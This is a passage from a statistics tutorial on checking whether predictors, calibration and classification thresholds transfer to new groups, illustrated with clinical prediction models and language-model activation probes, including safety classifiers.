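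Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case modeled on prompt edits and model swaps. The squared correlation was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 when the two were pooled. Schultzberg then used the pooled data to set a rule for releasing changes without an A/B test. The rule was meant to ensure that at most 5% of released changes failed to help, but 10.6% failed among the kind of change that the evaluation barely predicted. A rule fitted to that kind alone required an A/B test for every change.

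Schultzberg treats validating a benchmark across whole models as the extreme case of this mistake. Models can differ so much in ability that a benchmark ranks them well even if it can't predict the effect of a small change to one product. The benchmark can still be useful for choosing between models, and Landesberg also accepts pooled measures of a judge for that purpose.

The evidence for harm from pooling is a constructed example and a simulation, which show that harm can happen but not how often. Schultzberg's real data are 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how informative each headline was, and the online outcome was how many people clicked. The pooled squared correlation was only 0.023 after a correction for measurement noise, and the resulting rule released nothing without a test. Informativeness and clicks are different goals, so the weak relationship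 is not surprising. Each kind of headline change had 9 to 27 tests, too few to tell whether the ratings worked better for some kinds than for others.

Without a noise correction, a real relationship can look weak, whether or not the data are pooled. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true squared correlation is 0.6. Real differences between changes account for 80% of the variance in the measured evaluation effects and 50% of the variance in the measured online effects, so the observed squared correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A low correlation within groups is therefore stronger evidence of a poor predictor when both measurements are precise.

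A team that stops testing the changes it releases also stops collecting the outcomes that would reveal a problem. Schultzberg therefore recommends continuing to A/B test a random share of the changes that the rule would release.

### What R² compares the predictor with

Schultzberg's R² is a squared correlation. For held-out predictions, R² more often means

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictor) / (sum of squared errors of a baseline)

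The baseline predicts a single average for every case in a group. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if the predictor does as well as the baseline and negative if it does worse. There are three common choices of average:

- the mean of the test group, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in
- the mean of the training data, which someone could really have used as a prediction
- the mean of all the data, training and test groups together

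Suppose two groups of equal size have mean outcomes of 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. When the tester holds out each group in turn, the predictor predicts 1 for every case in the first group and 9 for every case in the second. Each prediction is 1 away from its group's mean, so the mean squared error is the square of that distance plus the variance within the group, or 1² + 1² = 2.

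| Baseline | Its predictions for the two groups | Its mean squared error | R² of the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-group mean | 0 and 10 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Overall mean | 5 and 5 | 26 | 0.92 |
| Training mean | 10 and 0 | 101 | 0.98 |

An R² of 0.92 or 0.98 is a fair score if the user wants to forecast the level of a new group, because the predictor gets both levels nearly right. But the predictor can't distinguish between cases in the same group, and within each group it does worse than always predicting that group's average. For a numerical outcome, this predictor is the equivalent of the group-only baseline for AUC.

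*The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R² on new data by comparing a model with one that predicts the training mean. Many calculations instead use the overall mean, which includes the test outcomes. *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (2016) points out that predicting the training mean then scores below zero. In leave-one-out cross-validation with n cases, the R² for that prediction is 1 − (n/(n − 1))², or −0.11 for 20 cases. The effect can be far larger when the tester holds out whole groups. In the example above, predicting the training mean gives an R² of 1 − 101/26, or −2.9. The low pooled AUCs in the previous section have the same cause.

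A negative R² inside a group doesn't always mean that the predictor ranks cases badly. With the test-group mean as the baseline, R² splits exactly into three terms:

R² = r² − (r − s_pred/s_out)² − (average error/s_out)²

Here r is the correlation in the group, and s_pred and s_out are the standard deviations of the predictions and the outcomes. The second term penalizes predictions that vary too much or too little, and the third penalizes predictions that are too high or too low throughout the group. If a predictor in the example scored every case exactly 2 points too high, its correlation would be 1 and its R² would be −3.

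Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, uses the second term to explain why a squared correlation overstates accuracy when predictions are miscalibrated. If the calibration slope is 0.5, so that the predictions are twice as spread out as they should be, this term cancels r², and R² is at most zero however strong the correlation. Software can hide the difference between r² and R². Simmons (2026) reports in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, that the most widely used cross-validation package for the language R computes a squared correlation in each fold, which can never be negative, even if the predictions are negatively correlated with the outcomes. The most common Python package uses the test-fold mean as a baseline and can give very negative values for the same predictions.

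### One fold at −8.077

Averaging R² across folds can mislead as badly as pooling the folds. Simmons investigated a figure in a psychology paper that seemed to show extreme overfitting in very simple models. The data came from 15 labs that repeated an experiment on sunk costs. Participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. The only predictor was whether they had imagined paying for the ticket or getting it for free.

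The lowest cross-validated R² in the figure was −0.881, for a sample of 113 people at Koç University in Istanbul. It was the average over ten folds, one of which had an R² of −8.077, so the other nine averaged about −0.08.

The model for that fold was nearly the same as the others. It predicted a rating of 6.39 for a free ticket and 1.19 more for a paid one. The model for another fold, which had an R² of 0.019, predicted 6.66 and 1.15 more. The main difference was in the test data. None of the 11 people in the fold with the very low R² gave a rating below 7, and most gave a 9. Their mean was 8.73, compared with 6.91 in the training data. R² divides by the error of a baseline that predicts the mean of these 11 ratings, and that baseline had hardly any error.

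With three folds instead of ten, the R² for the same sample was 0.027, even though each model had less training data. Larger test folds are less likely to contain only similar ratings. Calculating one R² from all the held-out predictions also gave less extreme results. The lowest value among the 15 labs was then −0.151 instead of −0.881, and the median was −0.031 instead of −0.128.

Simmons checked for overfitting directly by comparing the models' errors on training and held-out data, which were almost identical in all 15 samples. The largest difference in average absolute error was 0.06 points on the nine-point scale, and in 13 samples the squared errors were slightly smaller on the held-out data. This is good evidence against severe overfitting, but the models were still of little use for predicting individual ratings, with a median R² of only 0.051 on their own training data.

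Hawinkel and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with random folds and between 20 and 100 cases. When they averaged per-fold R² values using the test-fold mean as the baseline, the estimates varied widely and were far too low in small samples, and some bias remained with 100 cases. Using each fold's training mean gave less variable estimates, but they were still too low when the signal was weak. They recommend summing the squared errors over all folds before dividing, which gave an unbiased estimate.

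Their recommendation suits random folds, which differ only by chance. When the folds are whole groups, a single R² for all the predictions also rises when the predictor captures differences between groups, as it did in the example, where it reached 0.92. To exclude those differences, a tester can sum the predictor's squared errors over all groups, divide by the sum of squared deviations from each group's own mean, and subtract the result from 1. In the example this gives −1, as it should. Because the denominator covers all groups, a group with nearly identical outcomes can't dominate the result as the fold at Koç University did. This R² still falls when scores are too high or too low throughout a group, so the tester also needs the correlation within groups to see whether the ranking transferred.

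## Checking calibration in each held-out group

An AUC or correlation within a held-out group shows whether the ranking transferred, but not whether the probabilities did. For a yes-or-no outcome, a tester can check the probabilities with two small regressions on the group's held-out predictions, one to estimate the intercept error and the other to estimate the calibration slope.

### Two regressions for each group

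The tester takes the predictions from the model that did not train on the group and converts each probability p to log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)). The two regressions are

log-odds that y = 1 = a + L

log-odds that y = 1 = a′ + b × L

In the first, the weight on L is fixed at 1 (statistical software calls L an offset), so only a is estimated. The correction multiplies each predicted odds by eᵃ, and the fitted value of a makes the corrected predictions add up to the actual number of positives. The ideal value is zero. A negative value means the predictions for the group were too high overall, and a positive value means they were too low. Medical papers often call this intercept "calibration-in-the-large".

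The second regression gives the slope b, which is below 1 if the predictions are too extreme and above 1 if they are not extreme enough. A slope near 0 means the scores are almost unrelated to the outcome in this group, and a negative slope means higher scores tend to go with lower outcomes.

The intercept error should come from the first regression only, because in the second, a′ is the correction for a case with a predicted probability of 50%, and the group may have no such cases. Suppose half the cases in a group have a predicted risk of 5% and half 27%, while the true risks are 8% and 18%. The first regression gives an intercept of −0.26, since the predictions are slightly too high on average. The second gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1.0, which looks like a much larger error in the level.

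As long as b is positive, neither correction changes the order of the cases, so the AUC within the group stays the same. However, low slopes and low AUCs tend to occur together, because both result when the features carry less information about the outcome in a new group.

The tester fits both regressions in every group before combining anything. The reporting guidance by Debray and colleagues gives an example from pre-eclampsia research, where researchers measured calibration in each dataset before summarizing it across datasets.

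A single group's estimate can be very imprecise. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the approximate standard error of the intercept as

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the group's cases)

With 100 cases that all have a predicted risk of 30%, the standard error of the intercept is 1/√21, or 0.22. The 95% interval then extends about 0.43 either way in log-odds, so a correct prediction of 30% could look as if it should have been as low as 22% or as high as 40%. The standard error is larger when the predictions are spread out. With half the cases at 5% and half at 55%, it is 0.26. The slope, however, is hard to estimate when the predictions are close together. With half of 100 cases at 20% and half at 40%, its standard error is 0.47, which makes a slope of 0.5 hard to tell from the ideal of 1.

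### Fourteen studies with an average error near zero

In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) predict the risk of death or severe disability after a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that usually comes from a burst aneurysm. Their model uses six features, including the patient's age and condition on arrival and the aneurysm's size and location. They had 11,931 patients from 14 trials and hospital registries, and held out one of these studies at a time.

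The model was well calibrated on average, but its calibration varied widely between studies. The average intercept was −0.06, with a 95% interval from −0.37 to 0.24, and the average slope was 0.96. The intercepts of the individual studies ranged from −1.40 to 0.75, and for nine of the 14 the 95% interval excluded zero, with five above it and four below. The intercepts' average distance from zero was 0.47.

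An intercept of −1.40 multiplies the odds by about a quarter. A predicted risk of 50% means even odds, which become about 1 to 4, so the true risk is about 20%. At the other extreme, with an intercept of 0.75, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 68%.

The −1.40 comes from a trial with only 60 patients, and its interval runs from −2.08 to −0.71. At a predicted risk of 50%, the true risk could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so even at the upper end the model would seriously overestimate risk. Small samples don't explain all the large errors, because the intercept was also −1.03, with an interval from −1.34 to −0.72, in a registry of 433 patients from Utrecht. That registry had no data on three of the six features, so de Winkel and colleagues filled them in using patterns from the other studies, which may have contributed to the error.

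The model was not best calibrated where it ranked patients best. The registry with the highest AUC, 0.84, had a calibration intercept of 0.47 and a slope of 1.31. A large trial with nearly perfect calibration (intercept −0.02, slope 0.96) had an AUC of only 0.68, probably because it mostly admitted patients with good prospects, who are hard to tell apart. De Winkel and colleagues conclude that a researcher who tests a model on one outside dataset, as is usual, could form almost any opinion of it.

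They report an I² of 97% for the intercepts. I² is the share of the variation between the groups' estimates that comes from real differences, and not from the chance error in each estimate:

I² = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance from chance error)

If the true intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the standard error in each group is 0.1, I² is 0.25/0.26, or 96%. If the standard error is 0.5, I² is only 50%, although the groups differ just as much. A high I² is therefore good evidence that the groups differ, but not that they differ enough to matter, and a low I² may only mean that the groups are small. Reporting the spread of the intercepts as well helps. The 14 intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.64, which is enough to turn a predicted 50% into 35% or 65%.

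### Six hospitals where only the intercept varied

In the hemorrhage data the AUC, the slope and the intercept all varied a lot. Van de Meent, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, found a more selective pattern. They followed 1,453 pregnancies in six Dutch hospitals in which the fetus had stopped growing normally at an early stage. Their model predicts whether the baby will die or have a serious complication before leaving the hospital, which happened in 39% of cases. These are the results of holding out one hospital at a time:

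| Measure | Average | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0% |
| Calibration slope | 0.95 | 0.86 to 1.05 | 0% |
| Intercept | 0.04 | −0.42 to 0.50 | 83% |

At face value, the ranking and the spread of the predictions transferred to every hospital, but their level did not. If so, each hospital could keep the model and adjust a single number.

Most of the variation in the intercept came from one hospital, Groningen, and Van de Meent and colleagues suggest that its small sample of 147 patients may explain it. Among the three largest hospitals, I² for the intercept was 0%. They also calculated that a reliable test would need 1,816 patients in the held-out hospital, mainly because of the slope, but the largest hospital had 416. They therefore treat the comparison only as an impression of how consistent the model is.

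The small sample is not a full explanation, since I² already allows for chance error. With 147 patients and predictions as spread out as van de Meent and colleagues assumed in planning, the standard error of the intercept would be about 0.2. Groningen's intercept must have differed from the others by much more than that to produce an I² of 83%. But I² is unreliable with six hospitals, and finding no variation among three is weak evidence that there is none. The 0% for the slope is also weak evidence, because none of the hospitals had enough patients to measure the slope well.

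### Why the intercept changes

In the simplest case, only the base rate differs. For example, a disease is rarer in the new hospital, but patients who have it look the same as elsewhere, and so do patients who don't.

Groups can also differ in ways that the features don't capture. De Jong and colleagues list differences in who is eligible, how doctors manage patients and unmeasured characteristics. For example, two hospitals may admit patients with identical records, but one gets its patients later in the illness. Two benchmarks may also give a probe similar inputs even though one has harder questions.

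Or the outcome may have a different definition. If one benchmark's grader accepts only exact matches and another's accepts paraphrases, a language model could give the same answers on both and have a different accuracy on each. De Winkel and colleagues warn that slight changes in how researchers define or measure an outcome or a feature can severely disturb calibration. Their 14 studies used three outcome scales and followed patients for different lengths of time.

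You can't tell from the intercept alone which of these is responsible. In *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models*, Debray, Moons and colleagues (2013) point out that the intercept reflects every source of risk that the features don't explain. If a feature's effect differs between groups, part of that difference can also end up in the intercept.

An intercept error arises when a group has more or fewer positives than the predictor estimates from its features. A difference in the measured features does not by itself cause this error, because the predictor already takes them into account. In the 60-patient trial with the intercept of −1.40, 18% of patients had a poor outcome, close to the 20% across all the studies. But 78% had arrived in poor condition, compared with 20% overall, so the model predicted far more poor outcomes than there were.

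### Correcting for a different base rate

When only the base rate changes, Bayes' theorem gives the correction without any labels from the new group. If the evidence from the features is worth the same in both places, the tester can subtract the old base rate's log-odds and add the new one's:

shift = ln(new / (1 − new)) − ln(old / (1 − old))

If the base rate falls from 30% to 10%, the shift in log-odds is ln(0.1/0.9) − ln(0.3/0.7) = −2.20 + 0.85 = −1.35, which multiplies all the predicted odds by 0.26. A predicted 30% becomes 10%, 50% becomes 21%, and 80% becomes 51%.

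Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) state in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that this correction assumes the features have the same distribution among positives in both places, and likewise among negatives. This is plausible when the outcome causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms, but much less plausible when the features cause the outcome. For example, if a hospital has more deaths because its patients are older, and the model uses age, the predictions are already higher there, so the correction would count the difference twice. The original predictions also have to be calibrated where they came from, since adding a constant doesn't correct a slope.

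The hemorrhage studies show how reliable the formula is when nobody has checked its assumption. The third column below gives the formula's shift for a change from the overall rate of 20% to the study's own rate, and the last column gives the intercept that de Winkel and colleagues measured.

| Study | Share with a poor outcome | Shift from the base rate alone | Measured intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
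| Chicago registry | 40% | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MAPS trial | 8% | −1.06 | −0.91 |
| ISAT trial | 13% | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| 60-patient trial | 18% | −0.13 | −1.40 |

The correction would have removed most of the error in the first two studies. In ISAT it would have created an error, because 96% of the patients with a recorded grade had arrived in good condition and the model had already predicted few poor outcomes. In the last study it would have barely reduced a very large error.

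A tester who has the new group's features can check the assumption before relying on it. If it holds, the corrected predictions will average to the new base rate, but in ISAT they would have averaged well below that rate.

### Choosing an intercept for a new group

Debray and colleagues compared several ways to choose an intercept, using 12 studies with 10,014 patients in total who had a suspected blood clot in the leg. The share who had a clot ranged from 8% to 39% across the studies. They held out each study in turn, estimated the features' effects from the other studies, and set the intercept in each of these ways. They judged each way by the expected number of clots divided by the observed number, which should be 1. The table gives the range of this ratio across the held-out studies for three models. The model with four features covers only ten studies, because two had not recorded all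 four.

| Intercept | Two weak features | Three features | Four strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other studies | 0.42–2.38 | 0.49–2.07 | 0.67–1.95 |
| From the study with the most similar patients | 0.62–3.02 | 0.70–2.73 | 0.70–1.51 |
| From the study with the closest share of clots | 0.62–1.58 | 0.68–1.43 | 0.44–2.03 |
| Calculated from the local share of clots | 1.00–1.03 | 1.03–1.17 | 1.13–1.68 |
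| AUC in the held-out studies | 0.55–0.65 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.73–0.92 |

Of these, only the average intercept needs no information about the new group, but it could be wrong by a factor of more than two. Borrowing the intercept of the study with the closest share of clots worked well for the two-feature model in 10 of the 12 studies, but failed in the two with the highest and lowest shares, which had no close match. The choice of intercept had almost no effect on the AUC.

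In the fourth method, Debray and colleagues measured each feature as a difference from its local average and used the log-odds of the local share of patients with clots as the intercept. The result for two features looks almost perfect, but the local share came from the same patients used for the test, which made the test easier. A hospital would usually have to estimate that share from past records or published research.

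With four strong features, this method overestimated the number of clots in all ten studies. Debray and colleagues attribute this model's poor calibration to features whose effects differed between studies. That can't be the whole reason, because such differences should lead to underestimates in some studies too. The method also has an arithmetical flaw. Suppose the local share is 20% and the features put half the patients 1.5 above the log-odds of 20% and half 1.5 below. Their predicted risks are then 53% and 5%, which average 29% instead of 20%. This error grows as the features get stronger, which matches the pattern across the three models.

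A tester can avoid the flaw by finding the constant that makes the average prediction equal the local share of positives. The first of the two regressions does the same calculation, using only the total number of positives and not which cases they were. A hospital that has its patients' features and a reliable count of outcomes can therefore correct the intercept even if it can't link outcomes to individual patients.

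With labelled cases from the new group, the tester can run the regression and add the fitted intercept a to every score. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes this intercept-only update, which leaves the feature weights unchanged, and an alternative that also adjusts the slope. Estimating the slope takes many more cases, so updating only the intercept is usually safer when there are few labels. Hayes and colleagues used 100 labelled answers to recalibrate their predictor for each new language model. That is enough for a useful correction of the intercept, with a standard error of about 0.22 at a base rate of 30%.

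The cases used to choose the intercept can't also test it, because the correction makes the average prediction match the average outcome in those cases. In grouped cross-validation, the tester can use some of the held-out group's cases to update the intercept and test on the rest. Calibration is worth reporting both before and after the update, because users who have no local labels can only use the uncorrected predictions.

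### What group-specific intercepts can offer an unseen group

Since base rates vary so much, giving each group its own intercept during training seems natural. The two common ways to do this are a stratified model, which estimates a separate intercept for every training group, and a random-intercept model, which also assumes that the intercepts follow a bell curve and estimates its center and width. Both keep differences in the groups' overall risk from distorting the estimated effects of the features. Stratified models work poorly when groups have few positives, and the bell-curve assumption is hard to check when there are few groups.

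Neither model has an intercept for a group it was not trained on. With a stratified model, the user can choose an intercept from one of the training groups, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish each group's intercept and base rate. With a random-intercept model, the user can take the center of the intercept distribution, and the distribution's width indicates how wrong that could be. De Jong and colleagues cite evidence that predictions from the center are better calibrated than those from a model that ignores the groups, but they are still predictions for an average group.

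De Jong and colleagues instead propose selecting features whose effects are stable across held-out groups. This can reduce the need to re-estimate the effects locally. They note that it doesn't correct the overall level of the predictions, and that an intercept update will often still be necessary.

Once a few local labels are available, the width of the curve helps determine how much weight to give the local estimate. Suppose intercepts vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 labelled cases at a base rate of 30%, the local estimate has a standard error of 0.49. It is then about as uncertain as the average across groups, so the best guess is roughly halfway between the two. With 100 cases, the local estimate should get about 84% of the weight.

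A tester can accidentally give the predictor this advantage by using software that estimates the held-out group's intercept from that group's own outcomes. The result then shows how well the ranking and slope transfer, but leaves out the intercept error the predictor would have in a new group.

### Errors that cancel when groups are pooled

Some researchers fit a single calibration regression to all the held-out predictions together, as in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026). This can be misleading if the folds are groups with different intercept errors. Suppose the true log-odds are 1 higher than predicted in one hospital and 1 lower in another of the same size, with a slope of 1 in both. Among patients with a predicted risk of 73%, the true risk is 88% in the first hospital and 50% in the second, or 69% overall. Among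 patients with a predicted risk of 27%, the true risk is 31% overall. If the two hospitals have similar predictions centered on 50%, the pooled regression gives no intercept error and a slope of about 0.8. The tester would conclude that the predictions are slightly too extreme, when they are far too low in the first hospital and far too high in the second.

The same cancellation affects conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. The method uses separate calibration data to set a threshold so that the coverage, the share of sets that contain the true outcome, meets a stated rate such as 90%. This guarantee applies to new cases that resemble the calibration data, so coverage in a new hospital can differ from the stated rate.

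You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, using records from the hospitals of 82 intensive-care departments to predict whether patients would die in the hospital. They compared a single threshold for everyone with separate thresholds for patients with and without a certain measurement on record. They measured error as the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage. The table shows how much the separate thresholds changed this error, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements.

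| Predictor | Hospitals pooled | Calculated in each hospital, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Boosted decision trees | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Neural network | −1.2 | −0.1 |

For logistic regression and the neural network, most of the difference between the columns comes from hospitals' errors canceling when pooled. If coverage is 95% in one hospital and 85% in another, the pooled coverage is exactly 90%, although both hospitals are off by five points. A method can therefore reduce the pooled error a lot while reducing the errors in individual hospitals only a little.

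For the decision trees, the sign changes because of how pooling weights the hospitals. Patients without a given measurement come mostly from hospitals that seldom take it. Suppose 80% of such patients are in hospital A, where their coverage is 90%, and 20% are in an equally large hospital B, where it is 80%. Their pooled coverage is 88%, but the average of the two hospitals' coverage rates is 85%. You et al. show that this difference depends on whether coverage errors are related to how common the group is in each hospital. They caution that neither the pooled improvement for the trees nor its reversal is statistically significant. Their constructed examples are firmer evidence because they show that the two calculations can rank methods in opposite orders even with unlimited data.

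Overall coverage can also hide errors for one outcome. With the decision trees and separate thresholds, 89.5% of all sets contained the true outcome, but among patients who died only 16.1% did. Since fewer than 11% of patients died, the method could reach its target almost entirely by covering survivors. You and colleagues then multiplied the predicted odds by 4. This shifted the log-odds by 1.39, about as much as the worst error in the hemorrhage studies. After they recalculated the thresholds, coverage among patients who died rose to 59.3%. Dividing the odds by 4 instead lowered it to 2.4%. Neither change affected the AUC, and overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%. Setting thresholds by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8%, but 63.7% of all patients then got a set containing both death and survival, which a doctor can't act on.

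## Carrying a decision threshold to a new group

Most classifiers flag every case that scores above a fixed value, which is a simpler threshold than the one conformal prediction uses. People usually choose that value to meet a target error rate, commonly a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of negative cases score above the threshold. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of positive cases above it. Both rates depend on how high a group's scores are as well as on their order, so a classifier can rank the cases in a new group just as accurately as before and still make far more errors there.

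### An example with shifted scores

Suppose negatives' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and positives' scores with mean 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 44%. The AUC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The positive's score minus the negative's has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is 0.86.

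In a new group, every score is 1 higher. The gaps between positives and negatives are unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.86. But the old threshold is now 0.645 standard deviations above the negatives' mean, and 26% of negatives exceed it. The detection rate rises to 80%. Among 1,000 cases with 20 positives, the classifier now finds 16 positives instead of 9, but false alarms rise from 49 to 254. Raising the threshold by 1 restores both original rates.

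If every score is 1 lower instead, the false positive rate falls to 0.4% and the detection rate falls to 13%. Someone who counted only false positives would think the classifier had improved.

Subtracting 1 from every score, as a tester would to correct an intercept that is 1 too high, has the same effect as raising the threshold by 1. However, a correct intercept doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate. If only the base rate falls, the predicted probabilities become too high, but the false positive and false negative rates at the old threshold stay the same. A hospital that then corrects the intercept but keeps the old threshold changes both rates.

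### Rankings that transfer without their thresholds

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that judge whether a described situation breaks a written rule. Their data cover 20 regulatory domains, such as health privacy and financial regulation. For each domain, they fitted a difference-of-averages probe like that of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, then applied it to the other 19.

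The average AUC was 0.952 within domains and 0.943 across them, and none of the 380 combinations had an AUC below 0.79. The thresholds were much less reliable. A threshold set for 5% false positives in one domain gave a median false positive rate of 7% in the others, and in the worst twentieth of the combinations the rate reached 26 to 31% or more. With a threshold midway between the two classes, average accuracy fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, but in the worst cases it was 0.556, close to guessing.

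Some of this spread is due to chance, since the smallest domain had only 16 pairs of test cases. But other domains had 100 pairs, and with that many, chance alone would rarely turn 5% into 30%.

When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from the text and refitted the classifiers, the AUC rose by 0.003, so the stable AUC isn't evidence that the classifiers apply the rules. They apparently respond to descriptions that sound like violations. The 20 domains may share this cue, which could be why the ranking transferred so well.

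Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, took probes trained on one language model's activations and adapted them for use on another. They set a threshold that gave 5% false positives on harmless prompts from one dataset, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest, which are worded to resemble unsafe requests. The false positive rate was 31% for the adapted probes and 27% for probes trained directly on the new model, so most of the error came from the change of prompts.

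A threshold can also fail even when the ranking within each group is nearly perfect. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that use a language model's activations to judge whether a text contains the answer to a question. In one experiment, each scenario had a short background text. Positive cases added a sentence with the answer, and negative test cases added an irrelevant sentence.

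Within each scenario, the AUC was 1.000 for both language models tested. At the training threshold, however, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly) was only 0.638 for one model and 0.589 for the other, where guessing gives 0.5. Resetting the threshold on half of the test scenarios raised balanced accuracy on the other half to 0.898 and 0.920. Because the ranking within scenarios was almost perfect, most of the remaining error must come from scenarios that need different thresholds.

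The training negatives probably contributed to the failure. They were the background text with no added sentence, which made them easy to tell from the positives. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the training cases. With 168 cases and thousands of activation values for each, a classifier can usually separate its training cases perfectly. Their procedure would then put the threshold at the highest-scoring training negative, which leaves no margin for harder negatives. Training on irrelevant sentences raised balanced accuracy at the training threshold to between 0.68 and 0.77.

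This experiment provides little evidence of how well the classifiers understand a text, because a classifier using only single words scored above 0.989 after the same kind of threshold reset. It still clearly shows that a threshold can fail even when the ranking is good.

### What a drop in F1 can mean

F1 is a common score for classifiers with a fixed threshold. It combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive:

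F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + missed positives)

*Beyond the Fold*, the study of programs that detect facial movements, reports F1 and AUC with each of five datasets held out in turn and the threshold fixed at 0.5. Averaged over the 12 movements, F1 was 0.19 lower in the held-out dataset than in the others, while AUC was only 0.03 lower. For eyelid tightening, F1 fell by 0.39 and AUC by 0.03. *Beyond the Fold* concludes that the best threshold depends strongly on the dataset.

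F1 changes with the base rate, so it can differ between groups even if the threshold gives the same true and false positive rates in both. For example, a classifier that detects 80% of positives and has a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.84 if half the cases are positive and 0.24 if 2% are.

Raised cheeks, for example, appear in 50% of cases in one of the five datasets, where F1 was 0.848 and AUC was 0.931. They appear in 11.5% of cases in recordings of people with shoulder pain, where F1 was 0.419 and AUC was 0.837. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, no threshold could give an F1 above about 0.47 in the shoulder-pain data. Most of the drop in F1 would then come from the lower base rate and the somewhat weaker ranking, and resetting the threshold would recover little of it.

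The effect of a threshold is easier to see when the cases stay the same. Sadhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard, a classifier trained to spot harmful content, on their compliance cases. It had an AUC of 0.908 but an F1 of 0.158 at its original threshold, because it flagged very few violations. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs of cases per domain raised F1 to 0.766. The base rate was the same in both tests, so the gain came from the threshold.

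### When the ranking itself collapses

Moving the threshold doesn't help if the classifier no longer scores positives above negatives. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied probes that screen requests paired with a photograph. They trained each probe on one of two benchmarks and tested it on the other. Two vision-language models, four layers in each and both directions of transfer gave 16 combinations.

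Two kinds of failure occurred: threshold shift, in which the old cutoff is in the wrong place, and ranking collapse. A threshold meant to give a 5% false positive rate gave rates between 55% and 79.5% in one direction of transfer and between 1.7% and 13.6% in the other. Resetting the threshold on harmless cases from the new benchmark brought all 16 rates to between 4.2% and 5.1%.

The detection rate, averaged over the layers, was then only 6% to 14%, compared with 5% for flagging cases at random. Choosing the threshold with the test labels raised the detection rate by less than one percentage point. The AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.67. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned visual cues that predict the labels in one benchmark but not in the other.

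By comparison, probes trained on the new benchmark had detection rates of 34% to 89%. The higher figures are inflated because many of the test photographs had also appeared in training with other requests. When the training and test data shared no photographs, the locally trained probes detected 30% to 41%. This makes the gap smaller, but it is still large.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that ranking collapsed on a different kind of task. A classifier fitted to compliance data had an average AUC of 0.55 on seven datasets of harmful content. A classifier fitted to harmful content had an average AUC of 0.48 on compliance data, with 0.29 on questions about finance and 0.31 on questions about law. The low pooled AUCs discussed earlier can arise from combining different models' scores, but here a single classifier scored every case in each dataset, so the ranking itself was partly reversed.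 Someone could reverse the scores, but would need labelled positives to know that this was necessary.

The false positive rate alone can't distinguish threshold shift from ranking collapse. This table applies the old threshold of 1.645 to several versions of the bell-curve example, then resets it to give 5% false positives:

| Change in the new group | False positives, old threshold | Detected, old threshold | AUC | Detected after the reset |
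|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 44% | 0.86 | 44% |
| All scores 1 higher | 26% | 80% | 0.86 | 44% |
| All scores 1 lower | 0.4% | 13% | 0.86 | 44% |
| Only negatives 1 higher | 26% | 44% | 0.64 | 13% |
| Positives' mean falls to 0.2 | 5% | 7% | 0.56 | 7% |

The false positive rate rises to 26% whether all scores are higher or only the negatives' scores are. Resetting the threshold restores the original performance only if all scores moved together. In the last row, the false positive rate is exactly on target, but the classifier has become almost useless.

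### How to tell the cases apart

1. Apply the old threshold to the new group and record both error rates. Local negatives are enough to measure the false positive rate, but measuring the detection rate also takes labelled local positives. With unlabelled cases, a tester learns only what share the classifier flags, and this can change simply because the base rate has changed.
2. Set aside some local negatives and choose a new threshold so that the intended share of them, such as 5%, scores above it. This step uses no positives.
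3. Apply the new threshold to different local cases and measure the detection rate. This takes labelled positives and a second set of negatives to check the false positive rate.
4. Compare this detection rate with the rate at the same false positive rate in held-out cases from the original groups. If the two are similar, the threshold had shifted and the reset has fixed it. If the new rate is much lower, the ranking has become worse, at least among the high scores that matter at this threshold.

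A poor ranking can also mean that the new group is hard for any classifier. To check this, one can use Hocking and colleagues' comparison of Same and Other predictors, here measuring each predictor's detection rate at the same false positive rate. This requires enough labelled local cases of both classes to train and test a classifier.

The two failures can also occur together. In that case, resetting the threshold returns the false positive rate to its target but restores only part of the original detection rate.

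### Setting and testing on different cases

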